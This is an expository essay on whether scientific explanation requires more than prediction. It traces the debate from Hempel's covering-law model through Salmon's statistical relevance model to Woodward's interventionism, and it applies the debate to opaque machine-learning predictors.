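# Does scientific explanation require more than prediction? The debate and its bearing on opaque predictive models

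## Why were explanation and prediction once treated as the same thing?

In the philosophy of science, a theory of explanation is an account of what it takes to answer a question such as "Why did this happen?" Philosophers have disagreed about explanation since before Socrates, but the modern debate began in the 1940s, when Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that explaining an event and predicting it use the same reasoning, one after the event and the other before it. Much of the later debate is about what, if anything, they left out. It has recently extended to computer models that forecast well even though nobody can tell how they do it.

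Describing, predicting and explaining seem to be different activities. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, gives the example of a glass jar whose metal lid is stuck. Someone puts the top of the jar in warm water for a short while, and the lid comes off easily. A report of these events is a description. A cook who has seen the trick work many times can predict that it will work on the next jar without knowing why. The explanation is that the lid loosens because metal expands more than glass for the same rise in temperature, and because the lid is temporarily hotter than the glass under it.

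Hempel's scientific example comes from Galileo. Gunners had long known that a cannon shoots farthest when the barrel points 45 degrees above the horizontal, and they could have predicted the best elevation for any new gun. A speaker in Galileo's dialogue on the new sciences says that understanding why this happens matters far more than learning it from gunners or even from repeated trials. Galileo supplied the reason by deriving the gunners' rule from his laws of motion. In modern notation, and ignoring air resistance, a shot fired at speed v and angle θ over level ground travels a distance of v² sin(2θ)/g, where g is the acceleration of falling bodies. This distance is greatest at 45 degrees. It is also the same for any two angles equally far from 45, such as 40 and 50, a result that Galileo thought perhaps nobody had ever observed.

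So Galileo understood the rule better than the gunners did. For Hempel, this extra understanding was only the ability to deduce the rule from general laws.

### The covering-law model

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, divided every explanation into two parts. The explanandum is the sentence that describes what needs explaining. The explanans is the set of sentences that someone offers to account for it. Some sentences in the explanans state particular conditions (C₁, C₂, and so on) and others state general laws (L₁, L₂, and so on). Together they must entail the explanandum E:

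C₁, …, Cₖ and L₁, …, Lᵣ; therefore E.

Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions on a sound explanation:

- E follows from the explanans by deductive logic.
- The explanans contains general laws, and the deduction needs them.
- Observation or experiment could, at least in principle, test the explanans.
- The sentences of the explanans are true.

Hempel and Oppenheim admitted that the testability condition follows from the requirement of deduction, since anything that entails an observable event has at least one testable consequence. They listed it separately because people kept offering explanations that violated it. They had more difficulty with the truth condition. They considered requiring only that the evidence strongly support the explanans, but then an explanation could be correct in one century and incorrect in the next, if new evidence counted against it. By 1962 Hempel thought the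 strict requirement of truth too narrow. He turned to a notion that he and Oppenheim had introduced in 1948, the potential explanation, which meets the other requirements but may have false premises. This lets scientists ask whether an untested theory would explain a puzzling result.

Philosophers call this the covering-law model because the laws "cover" the event. They also call its deductive form the deductive-nomological model, from *nomos*, the Greek word for law.

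*20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses a standard example, the future position of Mars. The explanandum, or statement to be explained, is that Mars will be at a certain place on a certain date. The conditions are the masses of Mars and the sun and the present position and velocity of each. The laws are Newton's laws of motion and his law of gravity. The pull between the two bodies is GMm/d², where M and m are their masses, d is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration) converts the pull into an acceleration for each body. The acceleration determines how the velocity changes over the next instant, and the velocity determines how the position changes. The new positions give a new pull, and the steps repeat until the date in question. Calculus replaces these small steps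 with an exact solution. The conclusion counts as a deduction because the astronomer has no choice to make at any step.

The derivation also assumes that nothing else will disturb the two bodies on the way. Hempel pointed out that this is a claim about the future, since an unexpected comet could hit Mars. Even in celestial mechanics, forecasts cannot be derived from facts about the present alone.

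The same pattern applies when what is being explained is itself a law. Newton's laws, together with the earth's mass and radius, yield Galileo's law of falling bodies to a very close approximation.

Many sciences have no exceptionless laws, and Hempel and Oppenheim left statistical laws aside in 1948. Hempel took them up in 1962 with the case of a patient, John Jones, who has a streptococcal infection, receives penicillin and quickly recovers. Almost all such infections clear up quickly with penicillin, which makes Jones's recovery very probable without entailing it. The statistical version of the covering-law model requires high probability in place of entailment. If penicillin cured fewer than half of the patients who took it, citing the drug and the cure rate would therefore not explain Jones's recovery, even if he took it and got well.

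Statistical arguments also raise a difficulty that deductive ones do not. Suppose that a draw from urn number 1 yields a white ball with probability 0.99, while 999 other urns contain only black balls. Someone picks an urn by drawing one of a thousand numbered tickets, gets number 1, and then draws a ball. Considered as a draw from urn 1, the result is practically certain to be white. Considered as the result of the whole two-stage lottery, it has only a 0.00099 probability of being white, so it is practically certain to be black. Both arguments have true premises, yet they support opposite conclusions. Hempel responded by adopting the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's requirement of total evidence, under which anyone applying a statistical law must take into account everything known that bears on the outcome, including, in this case, the number on the ticket.

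The rule is sensible, but it is about what to believe. Hempel applied it to both explanations and forecasts, a good sign that he saw little difference between them.

### The symmetry thesis

The Mars derivation can serve as either a prediction or an explanation. An astronomer who works through it tonight predicts where the planet will be. If she gives the same derivation after Mars has arrived, to answer why it is there, she explains its position. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that the difference is only "of a pragmatic character", because it depends on what the person already knows and when.

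This is the symmetry thesis, and it makes two separate claims.

Hempel and Oppenheim held that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction if someone had known the explanans in time. They used this claim to separate good explanations from incomplete ones. For example, people say that a car overturned because a tyre blew out at high speed. Nobody could have predicted the accident from that information alone, since it includes no laws and too few of the conditions, so Hempel and Oppenheim considered the explanation incomplete. The philosopher Michael Scriven objected that investigators sometimes learn of a cause only through its effect, as when the collapse of a bridge is the only good evidence that a beam had metal fatigue. In such a case, no one was in a position to predict the collapse. Hempel replied that the claim is conditional and concerns what someone could have predicted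 if they had known the explanans, so it can be true even when nobody knew it.

The other claim is that every adequate prediction could have served as an explanation. In 1948 Hempel and Oppenheim said that the same formal analysis covers both. In 1962 Hempel wrote only that the claim "might be defended" for deductive predictions, and he gave it up for other predictions. Statisticians can soundly forecast next month's marriages or traffic deaths in the United States from past figures, but no one would take the forecast to explain them. Hempel's reason was that such forecasts go directly from an observed sample to a new one without using any general law. Critics have since produced counterexamples to both claims.

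### Why empiricists welcomed it

In 1929 Hempel spent a semester in Vienna, where, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Hempel*, he studied with Carnap, Moritz Schlick and Friedrich Waismann of the Vienna Circle. The Circle's philosophers distrusted grand language and wanted every factual claim to be tested against observation. After leaving Nazi Germany, Hempel began working with Oppenheim in Brussels.

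"Cause" was one of the words that empiricists distrusted. Since David Hume in the eighteenth century, they had argued that people observe one event following another but never observe the causing itself. The simplest theory of explanation says that to explain an event is to state its cause, but to an empiricist this replaces one obscure notion with another. The related notions of "law" and "would have happened" didn't help, because defining any of the three by the others is circular. Deduction and regularity seemed a more secure basis for a theory of explanation.

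Hempel accepted causal statements but interpreted them as claims about regularities. On his account, saying that moving a magnet near a wire loop causes a current means that such a current accompanies every such movement. Saying that a dropped cigarette caused a haystack to burn means that the cigarette fell in circumstances, not fully specified, in which a fire always follows. Hempel compared this second, vaguer kind of claim to a note saying that there is treasure hidden somewhere. For him, stating the conditions and the laws makes the claim more useful, just as narrowing down the location makes the note more useful.

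The link with prediction also gave empiricists a way to criticise bad explanations. Some biologists had explained the behaviour of living things by a "vital force". Hempel and Oppenheim objected that its defenders had no laws for this force and no way to test claims about it. They contrasted it with gravitational fields, which are also invisible, but physicists have laws for their strength and ways to test claims about them. An explanation may feel satisfying and familiar and still be empty, so whether anyone could have used it to make a prediction is a much clearer test.

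The point of explaining anything seems to be understanding. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel named two motives for science, the practical wish to foresee and control events and intellectual curiosity. He thought that one kind of argument could serve both. A covering-law explanation shows that, given the laws and the conditions, the event "was to be expected", and Hempel held that people understand why it happened in this sense. The philosopher Wesley Salmon later called this idea nomic expectability, meaning expectability on the basis of laws. If Hempel was right, explaining an event requires nothing more than showing that it was to be expected in this way.

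This account depends on the notion of a law, which Hempel never managed to define. Not every true generalisation is a law. If all members of the Greenbury School Board for 1964 are bald, that does not explain why any one of them is bald, whereas the law that gases expand when heated under constant pressure does help to explain why a particular gas expanded. One difference is that the gas law also implies that a gas nobody heated would have expanded if it had been heated under constant pressure. But empiricists had hoped to avoid claims about what would have happened, and Hempel conceded that the problem of characterising laws had proved "highly recalcitrant". Later philosophers often preferred to start from causes instead.

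### Opaque models

An opaque model is a learned predictive model whose workings people cannot read off from its parameters, even if all of them are visible. The model is a mathematical function f(x, θ), where x is the input, such as a patient's test results, and θ is a very long list of adjustable numbers, the parameters. A computer repeatedly runs the function on recorded cases, compares each output with the recorded answer y, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, for instance the average of (y − f(x, θ))². The developers then judge the model by its error on new cases that were not used in the fitting.

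Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, note that such a model typically has millions of these numbers and that the largest have trillions. None of the numbers has to stand for a physical quantity the way M stands for the mass of the sun. They also quote the philosopher Paul Humphreys's more general definition of opacity, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know everything about it that bears on knowledge of its results. Opacity in this sense is relative to a person and a time, so a model could stop being opaque as people learn more.

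Models of this kind separate prediction from explanation, which Hempel had joined. An engineer might fit one to centuries of recorded positions of Mars and find that it forecasts the planet's position as well as Newton's laws do. She would have a prediction, but it is hard to say what the explanans would be. She could write down the sentence "At every time t, Mars is at f(t, θ)" and validly deduce next year's position from it. Whether this deduction counts as an explanation depends on whether her sentence is a law or something closer to an accidental truth, like the one about the school board. Her forecast resembles Hempel's traffic forecasts, which extend a sample without a law, but the covering-law model gives no firm verdict without a definition of "law".

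This is why a debate from the 1940s has revived. Hooker and Hooker (2018), in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, describe the output of machine learning as "naked prediction", a forecast that may or may not also follow from a model whose terms people can interpret, and ask why science should not settle for it. Srećković, Berber and Filipović (2021), in *The Automated Laplacean Demon*, discuss the worry that the growing use of such methods will push aside the search for explanations. Boge, Grünke and Hillerbrand (2022), in *Minds and Machines Special Issue*, introduced a collection of papers under the title "Prediction Without Explanation?" The contrast with older science may be less sharp than this suggests. Andrews (2024), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, disputes the widespread belief that machine learning lets scientists draw conclusions from data without any theory.

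The word "explaining" is ambiguous in this setting, which causes confusion. A biologist using AlphaFold 2, a neural network that predicts the shapes into which proteins fold, may ask why a protein folds as it does or why the network predicted a particular shape. Buijsman and Durán, drawing on Srećković and colleagues, call an answer to the first question a phenomenon explanation and an answer to the second a process explanation. A perfect account of the network's calculations might show only that it relies on some correlation in its data, and the biologist would still not know what makes the protein fold.

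The question about the network is itself a problem for Hempel's account. Every parameter is stored and the rules of calculation are fixed, so anyone with enough patience could deduce the output from the input. The output therefore "was to be expected" in something very close to Hempel's sense. Yet a reader who checked the millions of multiplications would hardly say she now understood why the network gave that output.

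## Can we predict without explaining, or explain without predicting?

The symmetry thesis fails if some sound prediction explains nothing, or if some good explanation could not have served as a prediction. The covering-law model met little published criticism in its first ten years, but Salmon's *The Second Decade (1958-67)* describes a rather dramatic change around 1958. Douglas's *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* reports that most philosophers had abandoned the symmetry thesis by the late 1960s. But some of the counterexamples are much better than others, and Hempel had answers to several of them.

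### Sound deductions that explain nothing

Suppose a 10-metre flagpole stands on level ground and the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the pole, its shadow and the ray that just clears the top form a right-angled triangle. The length of the shadow is therefore s = h/tan θ, where h is the height of the pole and θ the angle of the sun, which gives about 17.3 metres. This derivation is a good covering-law explanation of the shadow's length.

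The same equation gives h = s tan θ, so someone who measures the shadow and the angle can deduce that the pole is 10 metres tall. Her deduction meets every condition that Hempel and Oppenheim set: the conclusion follows logically, the deduction needs the law about light, and the premises are testable and true. It is also a prediction in the sense that Douglas recommends, which depends on what the predictor knows rather than on dates, since from it she knows what a tape measure will show. But the pole is 10 metres tall because somebody made it that tall, not because its shadow is 17.3 metres long (although Bas van Fraassen later described a context in which the shadow does explain the height).

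In 1965 Hempel discussed a similar case, the simple pendulum. A pendulum of length l takes 2π√(l/g) to complete a full swing, so one 100 centimetres long takes about two seconds. We can deduce the time from the length or the length from the time, but Hempel admitted that people are much readier to call the first deduction an explanation. He suspected the reason was that we can change the length at will, and so change the time, but apparently can't do the reverse. He found this reason questionable, because we can also change a pendulum's time at will, "namely, by changing its length". He concluded that common sense gives no clear grounds for deciding which deductions explain.

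This reply is weak. Hempel changes the time by changing the length, which is what people mean when they say that the length explains the time. The time can also change while the length stays the same. On the moon, where g is about a sixth of its value on earth, the same 100-centimetre pendulum would take about five seconds to swing back and forth. Hempel excluded such cases by assuming that the pendulum stays where it is. Later philosophers built an account of explanation on interventions of this kind.

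Hempel had a better point about the direction of time. According to Fermat's principle, light travelling from a point A in air to a point B in water takes the quickest path. From the positions of A and B and the optical properties of air and water, a physicist can deduce that the light passes through some point C on the way. The deduction relies on the light's arrival at B, which happens after it passes C. Hempel saw no clear reason to deny that this is an explanation, since nobody had said precisely what it means for one event to "bring about" another. Critics who say that the flagpole deduction runs in the wrong direction do need to say what makes a direction right, but their failure to do so wouldn't mean that the shadow explains the pole.

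Besides the problem of direction, there is a problem of irrelevance. Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, credits Henry Kyburg with this example. Someone casts a "dissolving spell" on a sample of table salt and puts the salt in water, where it dissolves. The spell has nothing to do with why the salt dissolves, yet the result follows deductively from the facts of the case and the generalisation that all samples of salt under a dissolving spell dissolve in water. The argument needs that generalisation, anyone can test it by casting the spell on more salt, and all the premises are true. The generalisation even passes the test that separated the gas law from the generalisation about the bald school board, because it supports a claim about what would have happened. If somebody had cast the spell on the salt in the kitchen cupboard and put it in water, that salt would have dissolved too.

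Salmon's own example is about John Jones, who regularly takes his wife's birth-control pills and does not become pregnant. Every man who regularly takes birth-control pills avoids pregnancy, so Jones does too. This argument is also valid and testable, has true premises, and depends on a generalisation without exceptions. A defender of Hempel could deny that these generalisations are laws, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the denial would need a principled basis, and there is no generally accepted one.

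Statistical arguments can go wrong in the same way. Almost all colds clear up within a week of taking vitamin C, so a patient who takes it can expect to be well within a week. This argument has the same form as Hempel's penicillin explanation. But Salmon took controlled trials to show that colds clear up just as often without the vitamin. He made a similar point about psychoanalysis. Many neurotic patients improve during treatment, but many others improve without it, and we cannot say that the treatment explains the improvement until someone compares the two rates.

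These cases lack a comparison, and Hempel's conditions did not require one. In 1965 he added a "requirement of maximal specificity", similar to the rule of total evidence that he had used for the urns. Salmon argued that this does not exclude his examples. The requirement prevents people from leaving out relevant facts, whereas the spell and pills examples include irrelevant ones. An irrelevant fact does no harm if we only want to establish that the salt will dissolve, but it gives us a wrong answer if we want to know why it dissolved.

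### The barometer and the storm

The spell doesn't change the probability that the salt dissolves. A harder case is a fact that changes what we should expect but doesn't explain the outcome. Douglas gives the familiar example of a barometer, whose falling needle is a good sign of rain but a "lousy explanation" of it.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose air pressure is low on 20 per cent of days. The instrument is imperfect, so the needle falls with probability 0.9 when the pressure is low and 0.1 when it is not. A storm follows with probability 0.8 when the pressure is low and 0.05 when it is not. Given the pressure, the needle and the storm are independent. The expected results over a thousand days are as follows.

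| Pressure | Days | Storm follows | Needle falls | Needle falls and storm follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 | 160 | 180 | 144 |
| Not low | 800 | 40 | 80 | 4 |
| All days | 1,000 | 200 | 260 | 148 |

Storms follow on 200 of the thousand days, so with no other information, the probability of a storm on a given day is 0.20. The needle falls on 260 days, and storms follow on 148 of them. The probability of a storm after a falling needle is therefore 148/260, or about 0.57, which makes the needle useful to anyone planning to go sailing.

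Now suppose that we already know the pressure. On low-pressure days when the needle falls, the probability of a storm is 144/180 = 0.8, the same as on low-pressure days in general. On days when the needle falls but the pressure is not low, it is 4/80 = 0.05, the same as on all days without low pressure. Once we know the pressure, the needle adds no information about the storm, so philosophers say that the pressure screens off the needle from the storm. The needle does not screen off the pressure, because among the 260 days when the needle falls, the probability of a storm is still 0.8 if the pressure is low and 0.05 if it is not.

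Hempel considered a medical case with the same structure. Koplik spots, small whitish spots inside the cheeks, are an early sign of measles. If they are always followed by the rest of the disease, a doctor who sees them can deduce that the patient will have a fever. Hempel agreed that we would not want to say the patient had a fever because he had spots. He suggested we may be reluctant because we doubt that the connection is a law. Perhaps a small injection of measles virus into the cheek would produce the spots without the disease. If so, there would be no law, and therefore no covering-law explanation.

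This defense works for signs that can occur without what they indicate, such as a falling barometer, because anyone can push the needle down by hand. It doesn't help with hexed salt, which always dissolves, or with the flagpole, where the law about light is not in doubt. The defense is also odd because Hempel wanted to avoid relying on causes, yet he imagined what would happen if a doctor produced the spots artificially.

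By 1965 Hempel regarded it as an "open question" whether every adequate prediction could have served as an explanation, partly because of an unsettled dispute about statistical inference. A long record of coin tosses is a good basis for forecasting the proportion of heads in the next series. On Carnap's theory of probability, the forecast needs no law, so it could not be an explanation. On other theories, it is sound only if the tosses are a random experiment with stable probabilities. That assumption is a statistical law, which would make the forecast a potential explanation. But settling this dispute would not save the claim that every adequate prediction could explain, because the arguments about the salt, the pills and the flagpole all contain general premises and do not explain their conclusions.

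### Salmon's statistical relevance model

Salmon concluded that Hempel was wrong to treat explanations as arguments. An argument is good if its premises support its conclusion, and irrelevant premises don't weaken that support, but they do ruin explanations. On Salmon's statistical relevance model, an explanation is a collection of information about what makes a difference to the probability of an outcome.

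The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the details. Let A be a class of cases and B the property that we want to explain. A factor C is statistically relevant to B within A if P(B | A and C) differs from P(B | A), where P(B | A) is the probability of B among the cases in A. To explain why a particular member of A has B, we state:

- the overall probability of B in A;
- a division of A into groups with different probabilities of B, such that no further relevant factor would divide any group again, together with the probability in each group;
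- the group to which this case belongs.

For the storm, A is the class of all days, and the overall probability of a storm is 0.20. Pressure divides A into low-pressure days, when the probability is 0.8, and other days, when it is 0.05. The explanation then states that this was a low-pressure day. It leaves out the needle because dividing the days by the needle alone would leave groups that pressure could divide again, and dividing the low-pressure days by the needle would produce two groups with the same probability. The model also gives the right answer about the pills, which don't change the probability of pregnancy among men but do among women.

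In Salmon's version of the streptococcus case, some strains of the bacterium resist penicillin. There are then four kinds of patient, depending on whether they receive the drug and whether their strain resists it. Salmon supposes that untreated patients with either strain and treated patients with a resistant strain all have the same probability of a quick recovery. The model puts these three kinds of patient in one group and treated patients with a non-resistant strain in another. So to explain a patient's quick recovery, the model requires us to know both that he took penicillin and that his strain was not resistant.

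None of this requires a high probability. If only a fifth of the treated patients with a non-resistant strain recovered quickly, the same information would still explain why one of them did and why another did not. Salmon accepted this result, although he knew many people would find it hard to believe. He reasoned that if an outcome really is a matter of chance and we have stated everything that affects the chance, there is nothing left to add, however the case turns out.

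The model handles irrelevance well but has trouble with the direction of explanation. Statistical relevance is symmetric, so if C changes the probability of B, then B changes the probability of C. The length of a flagpole's shadow is as relevant to the pole's height as the height is to the length, so the model still has trouble ruling out the shadow as an explanation of the height.

Screening off does not solve the problem either. Imagine a world in which falling needles cause low pressure and low pressure causes storms. The needle falls on 26 per cent of days. The pressure is low with a probability of about 0.69 after the needle falls and about 0.03 otherwise, and the probabilities of a storm are as before. The expected results over a thousand days match the table above, and the pressure still screens off the needle from the storm. But preventing the needle from falling would prevent some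 storms in this world and none in ours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes more generally that probabilities leave causal structure greatly underdetermined, and reports that Salmon later gave up trying to define explanation in purely statistical terms.

### Explanations that could not have been forecasts

Hempel claimed both that explanations predict and that predictions explain, but he defended the first claim for longer. In 1965 he still called it sound, because he thought any acceptable explanation must show that the event was to be expected, at least with reasonable probability.

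Michael Scriven's best-known counterexample is paresis, a severe brain disease that syphilis can cause years after the infection. Only people with syphilis get paresis, but most people with syphilis never do. If all we know about a patient is that he has syphilis, we should predict that he will not develop paresis. Scriven thought that if the patient develops it anyway, his syphilis explains why.

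Hempel replied that only people who buy a ticket can win the Irish sweepstakes, but buying a ticket does not explain why a man won. This is persuasive if we want to know why he won and the other ticket-holders did not. But if we want to know why he won and his brother, who never enters lotteries, did not, the ticket is a reasonable answer. Likewise, syphilis explains why this patient has paresis when people without syphilis do not, but not why he has it when most other people with syphilis do not. Hempel was right that Scriven's explanation leaves something out, but that doesn't mean syphilis explains nothing. Salmon's model counts it as relevant because it raises the probability of paresis from zero.

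Hempel also tried to say what was missing, using the example of skin cancer. Strong ultraviolet radiation causes cancer in some people exposed to it, but not in most. Hempel suggested that the full explanation also includes the fact that this person was sensitive to radiation and a law that sensitive people develop cancer when exposed. Anyone who had known all this could have predicted the cancer. The cancer itself may be the only evidence of the sensitivity, and Hempel called explanations of this kind "self-evidencing". He denied that they are circular. Someone who asks why a thing happened already accepts that it did, so the explanation does not have to prove it.

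Hempel also gave the example of a star whose spectrum contains dark lines. Astronomers explain the lines by the presence of certain elements in the star's atmosphere, even if the lines are their only evidence that the elements are there. This is a good example because a well-supported theory connects each element with its own lines. By contrast, until somebody finds a separate test for sensitivity to radiation, which Hempel thought quite possible, calling a patient "sensitive" adds little to saying that he was exposed and fell ill. Sensitivity then resembles the "vital force" that Hempel and Oppenheim had rejected.

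Scriven also argued from evolution that biologists can explain why a species survived even though they could not have predicted it. An organism's fitness depends on its environment, and nobody can forecast how the environment will change. Hempel replied to a similar argument by Stephen Toulmin, who had observed that no scientist ever used Darwin's theory to predict the emergence of a new species. Hempel distinguished the story of evolution from the theory of mutation and natural selection. The story includes the appearance and extinction of the dinosaurs but does not explain them. The theory helps to explain the extinction only if we add many hypotheses about the dinosaurs' surroundings and competitors. Hypotheses specific enough to make the extinction probable would also have allowed us to predict it with the same probability.

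Hempel's reply convincingly answers Scriven's point about the environment. Suppose that a lake dries up and only the fish that can breathe air survive. The drought is part of the explanation, so someone who knew it was coming could have predicted which fish would survive. Evolutionary biologists can also make predictions in Douglas's sense, which includes claims about undiscovered evidence of the past, such as fossils. But Hempel must treat many biological explanations as incomplete at best, because biologists can often say that a trait helped a species survive without being able to say how probable it made survival.

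The same issue arises outside biology. Hempel conceded that it is an "almost trivial truth" that deductive explanations could have been predictions, since their premises entail the event. Scriven denied that every explanation contains such premises. In an example Salmon uses to present Scriven's view, a car's radiator burst because someone left the car outside overnight without antifreeze and the temperature fell to 10 degrees Fahrenheit. Scriven considers this explanation complete. On his view, we can cite the law that water expands when it freezes if someone challenges the explanation, but the law justifies the explanation and is not a missing part of it. Kitcher lists among the major objections to Hempel that people often accept a statement as explanatory with no idea how to turn it into a derivation.

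Hempel replied that causal claims imply laws, whether or not the speaker can state them. An experienced carpenter may judge the area of a circle very accurately without being able to define it mathematically, and the mathematical definition is still correct. Even if we accept this, and the car's owner has implied that somebody with enough information could have predicted the burst radiator, he may have no idea how to make the prediction himself, since he doesn't know how long the water took to freeze or how much pressure the metal could bear. So people can explain what they could not have predicted, even if Hempel's conditional claim is true.

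Radioactive decay is a harder case for Hempel because, according to quantum theory, there is no further fact from which we could predict which atoms will decay. Half of any large sample of radon decays in 3.82 days, so a given atom has a probability of about 0.0075 of decaying in the next hour. The philosopher N. R. Hanson claimed that physicists can completely explain a single decay after it happens, although they could not have predicted it. Hempel replied that because the laws are statistical, they provide only a probabilistic explanation, just as they provide only a probabilistic prediction. That is a fair reply to Hanson, but Hempel also required the probability to be high, so he has no explanation when one of these atoms does decay within the hour.

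The demand for high probability leads to other strange results, as Hempel recognised. Ten tosses of a fair coin can produce 1,024 different sequences, each with probability 1/1,024. When one occurs, Hempel's model can explain why any particular one of the other 1,023 did not, because its failure to occur had probability 1,023/1,024. The model cannot explain why all 1,023 failed to occur, because that is the same as explaining why the actual sequence occurred, which had a probability of only 1/1,024. Hempel accepted this as an inevitable feature of statistical explanation, but it looks more like a reason to drop the high-probability requirement.

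In *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, Salmon credits Peter Railton with identifying the underlying problem. Nomic expectability requires both that laws cover an event and that they make it probable, and an improbable decay meets only the first requirement. Railton and Salmon both gave up expectability but kept the idea that an explanation shows how an event fits into the patterns of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises another possibility, that quantum theory explains only the probability of a decay and not the decay itself. Hempel could then maintain the link between explanation and prediction, since physicists can deduce the probability from the theory. But he would have to accept that nothing explains why this atom decayed in this hour.

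## What does an explanation add to a correlation?

A falling barometer needle is correlated with storms but does not explain them. Philosophers have made three main proposals about what an explanation adds. The first is that it shows what would happen if something changed. The second is that it describes the process or mechanism that produced the event. The third is that it derives the event by a pattern of reasoning that also accounts for many others.

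### Seeing and doing

In the invented weather figures above, storms follow on 20 per cent of all days and on 57 per cent of days when the needle falls. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, describes an experiment that would show whether the needle causes the storms. A random number generator decides whether the needle should read high or low, and someone moves it there and drives a nail through the dial. The generator has no connection with the weather, so the pressure is low on 20 per cent of the days when a nail holds the needle down, just as it is on other days. The probability of a storm on those days is therefore

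0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.20.

When the needle falls by itself, the pressure is low about 69 per cent of the time, so storms are more likely then. Seeing the needle fall is evidence about the pressure, but forcing it down is not. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this difference with a "do" operator, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains. The probability of a storm is 0.57 when we see the needle fall, written P(storm | needle falls), but 0.20 when we force it down, written P(storm | do(needle falls)).

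Woodward calls a change of this kind an intervention. It need not involve people, since a natural event can have the right features too. Suppose we want to know whether a drug helps patients recover. Assigning the drug to some of them is an intervention if it meets four conditions:

- The assignment alone changes whether a patient takes the drug.
- The claim that we are testing implies that this change will affect recovery.
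- The assignment affects recovery, if at all, only through the drug. It fails this condition if patients feel better just from learning that they are in the treatment group.
- The assignment does not go along with other causes of recovery, as it would if the healthier patients got the drug.

On Woodward's account, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. An explanation uses such relationships to answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". Suppose a gas in a rigid container warms from 300 to 330 kelvin and its pressure rises by 10 per cent. The new pressure can be derived from the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, where P is the pressure, V the volume, T the temperature, n the amount of gas and R a constant. Hempel would count this derivation as an explanation because it shows that the pressure was to be expected. For Woodward, it explains because the law also implies that the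 pressure would have risen by 20 per cent if the gas had reached 360 kelvin, and would have stayed the same if the container had grown by 10 per cent as the gas warmed.

This deals with the examples that troubled Hempel. John Jones wouldn't become pregnant if he stopped taking birth-control pills, so the pills don't explain why he isn't pregnant. Making a flagpole taller lengthens its shadow, but lengthening the shadow by using a lower lamp doesn't change the pole's height. Hempel pointed out that we can change a pendulum's period by changing its length, but that isn't an intervention on the period, because it acts on the length directly and not through the period.

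Woodward also avoids the problem of defining a law. He asks instead whether a generalisation is invariant, meaning that it would continue to hold under at least some interventions on the things it relates. He supposes that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on 8 January 1999 were dimes. Putting a penny in the pocket would not have turned it into a dime, so the generalisation explains nothing about the coins. Invariance comes in degrees. Hooke's law, which says that a spring pulls back in proportion to how far we stretch it, holds only until the spring breaks, but it still explains the pull of a spring that hasn't broken. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), Newton's law of gravitation explains a stone's fall more deeply than Galileo's law does, because we can also use it to work out how fast the stone would fall if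 the earth had a different mass or the stone were far above the ground.

### Three causal diagrams for the same data

Nobody needs to nail down a needle if ordinary records can show what causes what. Often they can't. Three different causal diagrams fit the weather figures exactly. In the first, the pressure affects both the needle and the storm. In the second, as in the imaginary world described earlier, the needle affects the pressure, which affects the storm. In the third, the storm affects the pressure, which affects the needle. The probability of low pressure, a falling needle and a storm on the same day is the same in all three:

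- Pressure first: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.144.
- Needle first: 0.26 × 0.692 × 0.8 ≈ 0.144.
- Storm first: 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.144.

The other seven combinations of pressure, needle and storm also match. But the diagrams disagree about what would happen if someone intervened:

| Causal diagram | Storm if we see the needle fall | Storm if we force the needle down | Storm if we force the pressure down |
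|---|---|---|---|
| Needle ← pressure → storm | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Needle → pressure → storm | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Storm → pressure → needle | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Suppose a forecaster predicts a storm whenever the needle falls and fair weather whenever it doesn't. She is right on 836 days in a thousand, whichever diagram is true. Someone then nails the needle low on a random half of the days and high on the other half. She will now be right only half the time if the first diagram is true, but still on about 75 per cent of days if the second is. She could not have told from her record which to expect. Nor could a better forecaster working from the same kind of data, because even perfect knowledge of the observed probabilities would not rule out any of the three diagrams.

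Observation rules out some diagrams. If the needle and the storm were independent causes of low pressure, they would not be correlated, but they are. Background knowledge rules out the third diagram, because storms come after the pressure drops. Woodward accepts that people can support causal claims without experiments, but he thinks those claims are still about how an experiment would turn out.

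On this view, an explanation adds information about interventions to a correlation. In a way this keeps explanation close to prediction, since "the storm would come even if we held the barometer needle up" is a forecast about an experiment. But no one could get this forecast by extending the record of observed days.

### Objections to interventionism

One objection to Woodward's account is that it is circular. To intervene on the needle is to cause it to move, so he is using causes to say what causes are. Woodward agrees that he has not reduced causation to anything else, but he replies that we can tell whether the nail is an intervention without already knowing whether the needle causes storms. We need to know only about other causal relationships, such as whether the random number generator affects the weather. People who run drug trials also rely on knowledge of other causal relationships,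 and they still learn whether drugs work. This is a good answer to the charge that the account is empty, but it would have disappointed Hempel, who wanted a theory of explanation that didn't take causes for granted.

Some interventions also seem impossible. The moon's gravity causes the tides, but anything massive enough to move the moon might also pull on the oceans directly, which would break the condition that the change must act only through the moon. Woodward thinks it is enough that we can use Newton's theory to work out what the tides would do if the moon alone were somewhere else. That seems right for the moon, because the theory is well tested. It is much less clear what changing a raven into a kitten would mean, and Woodward doubts that being a raven causes anything.

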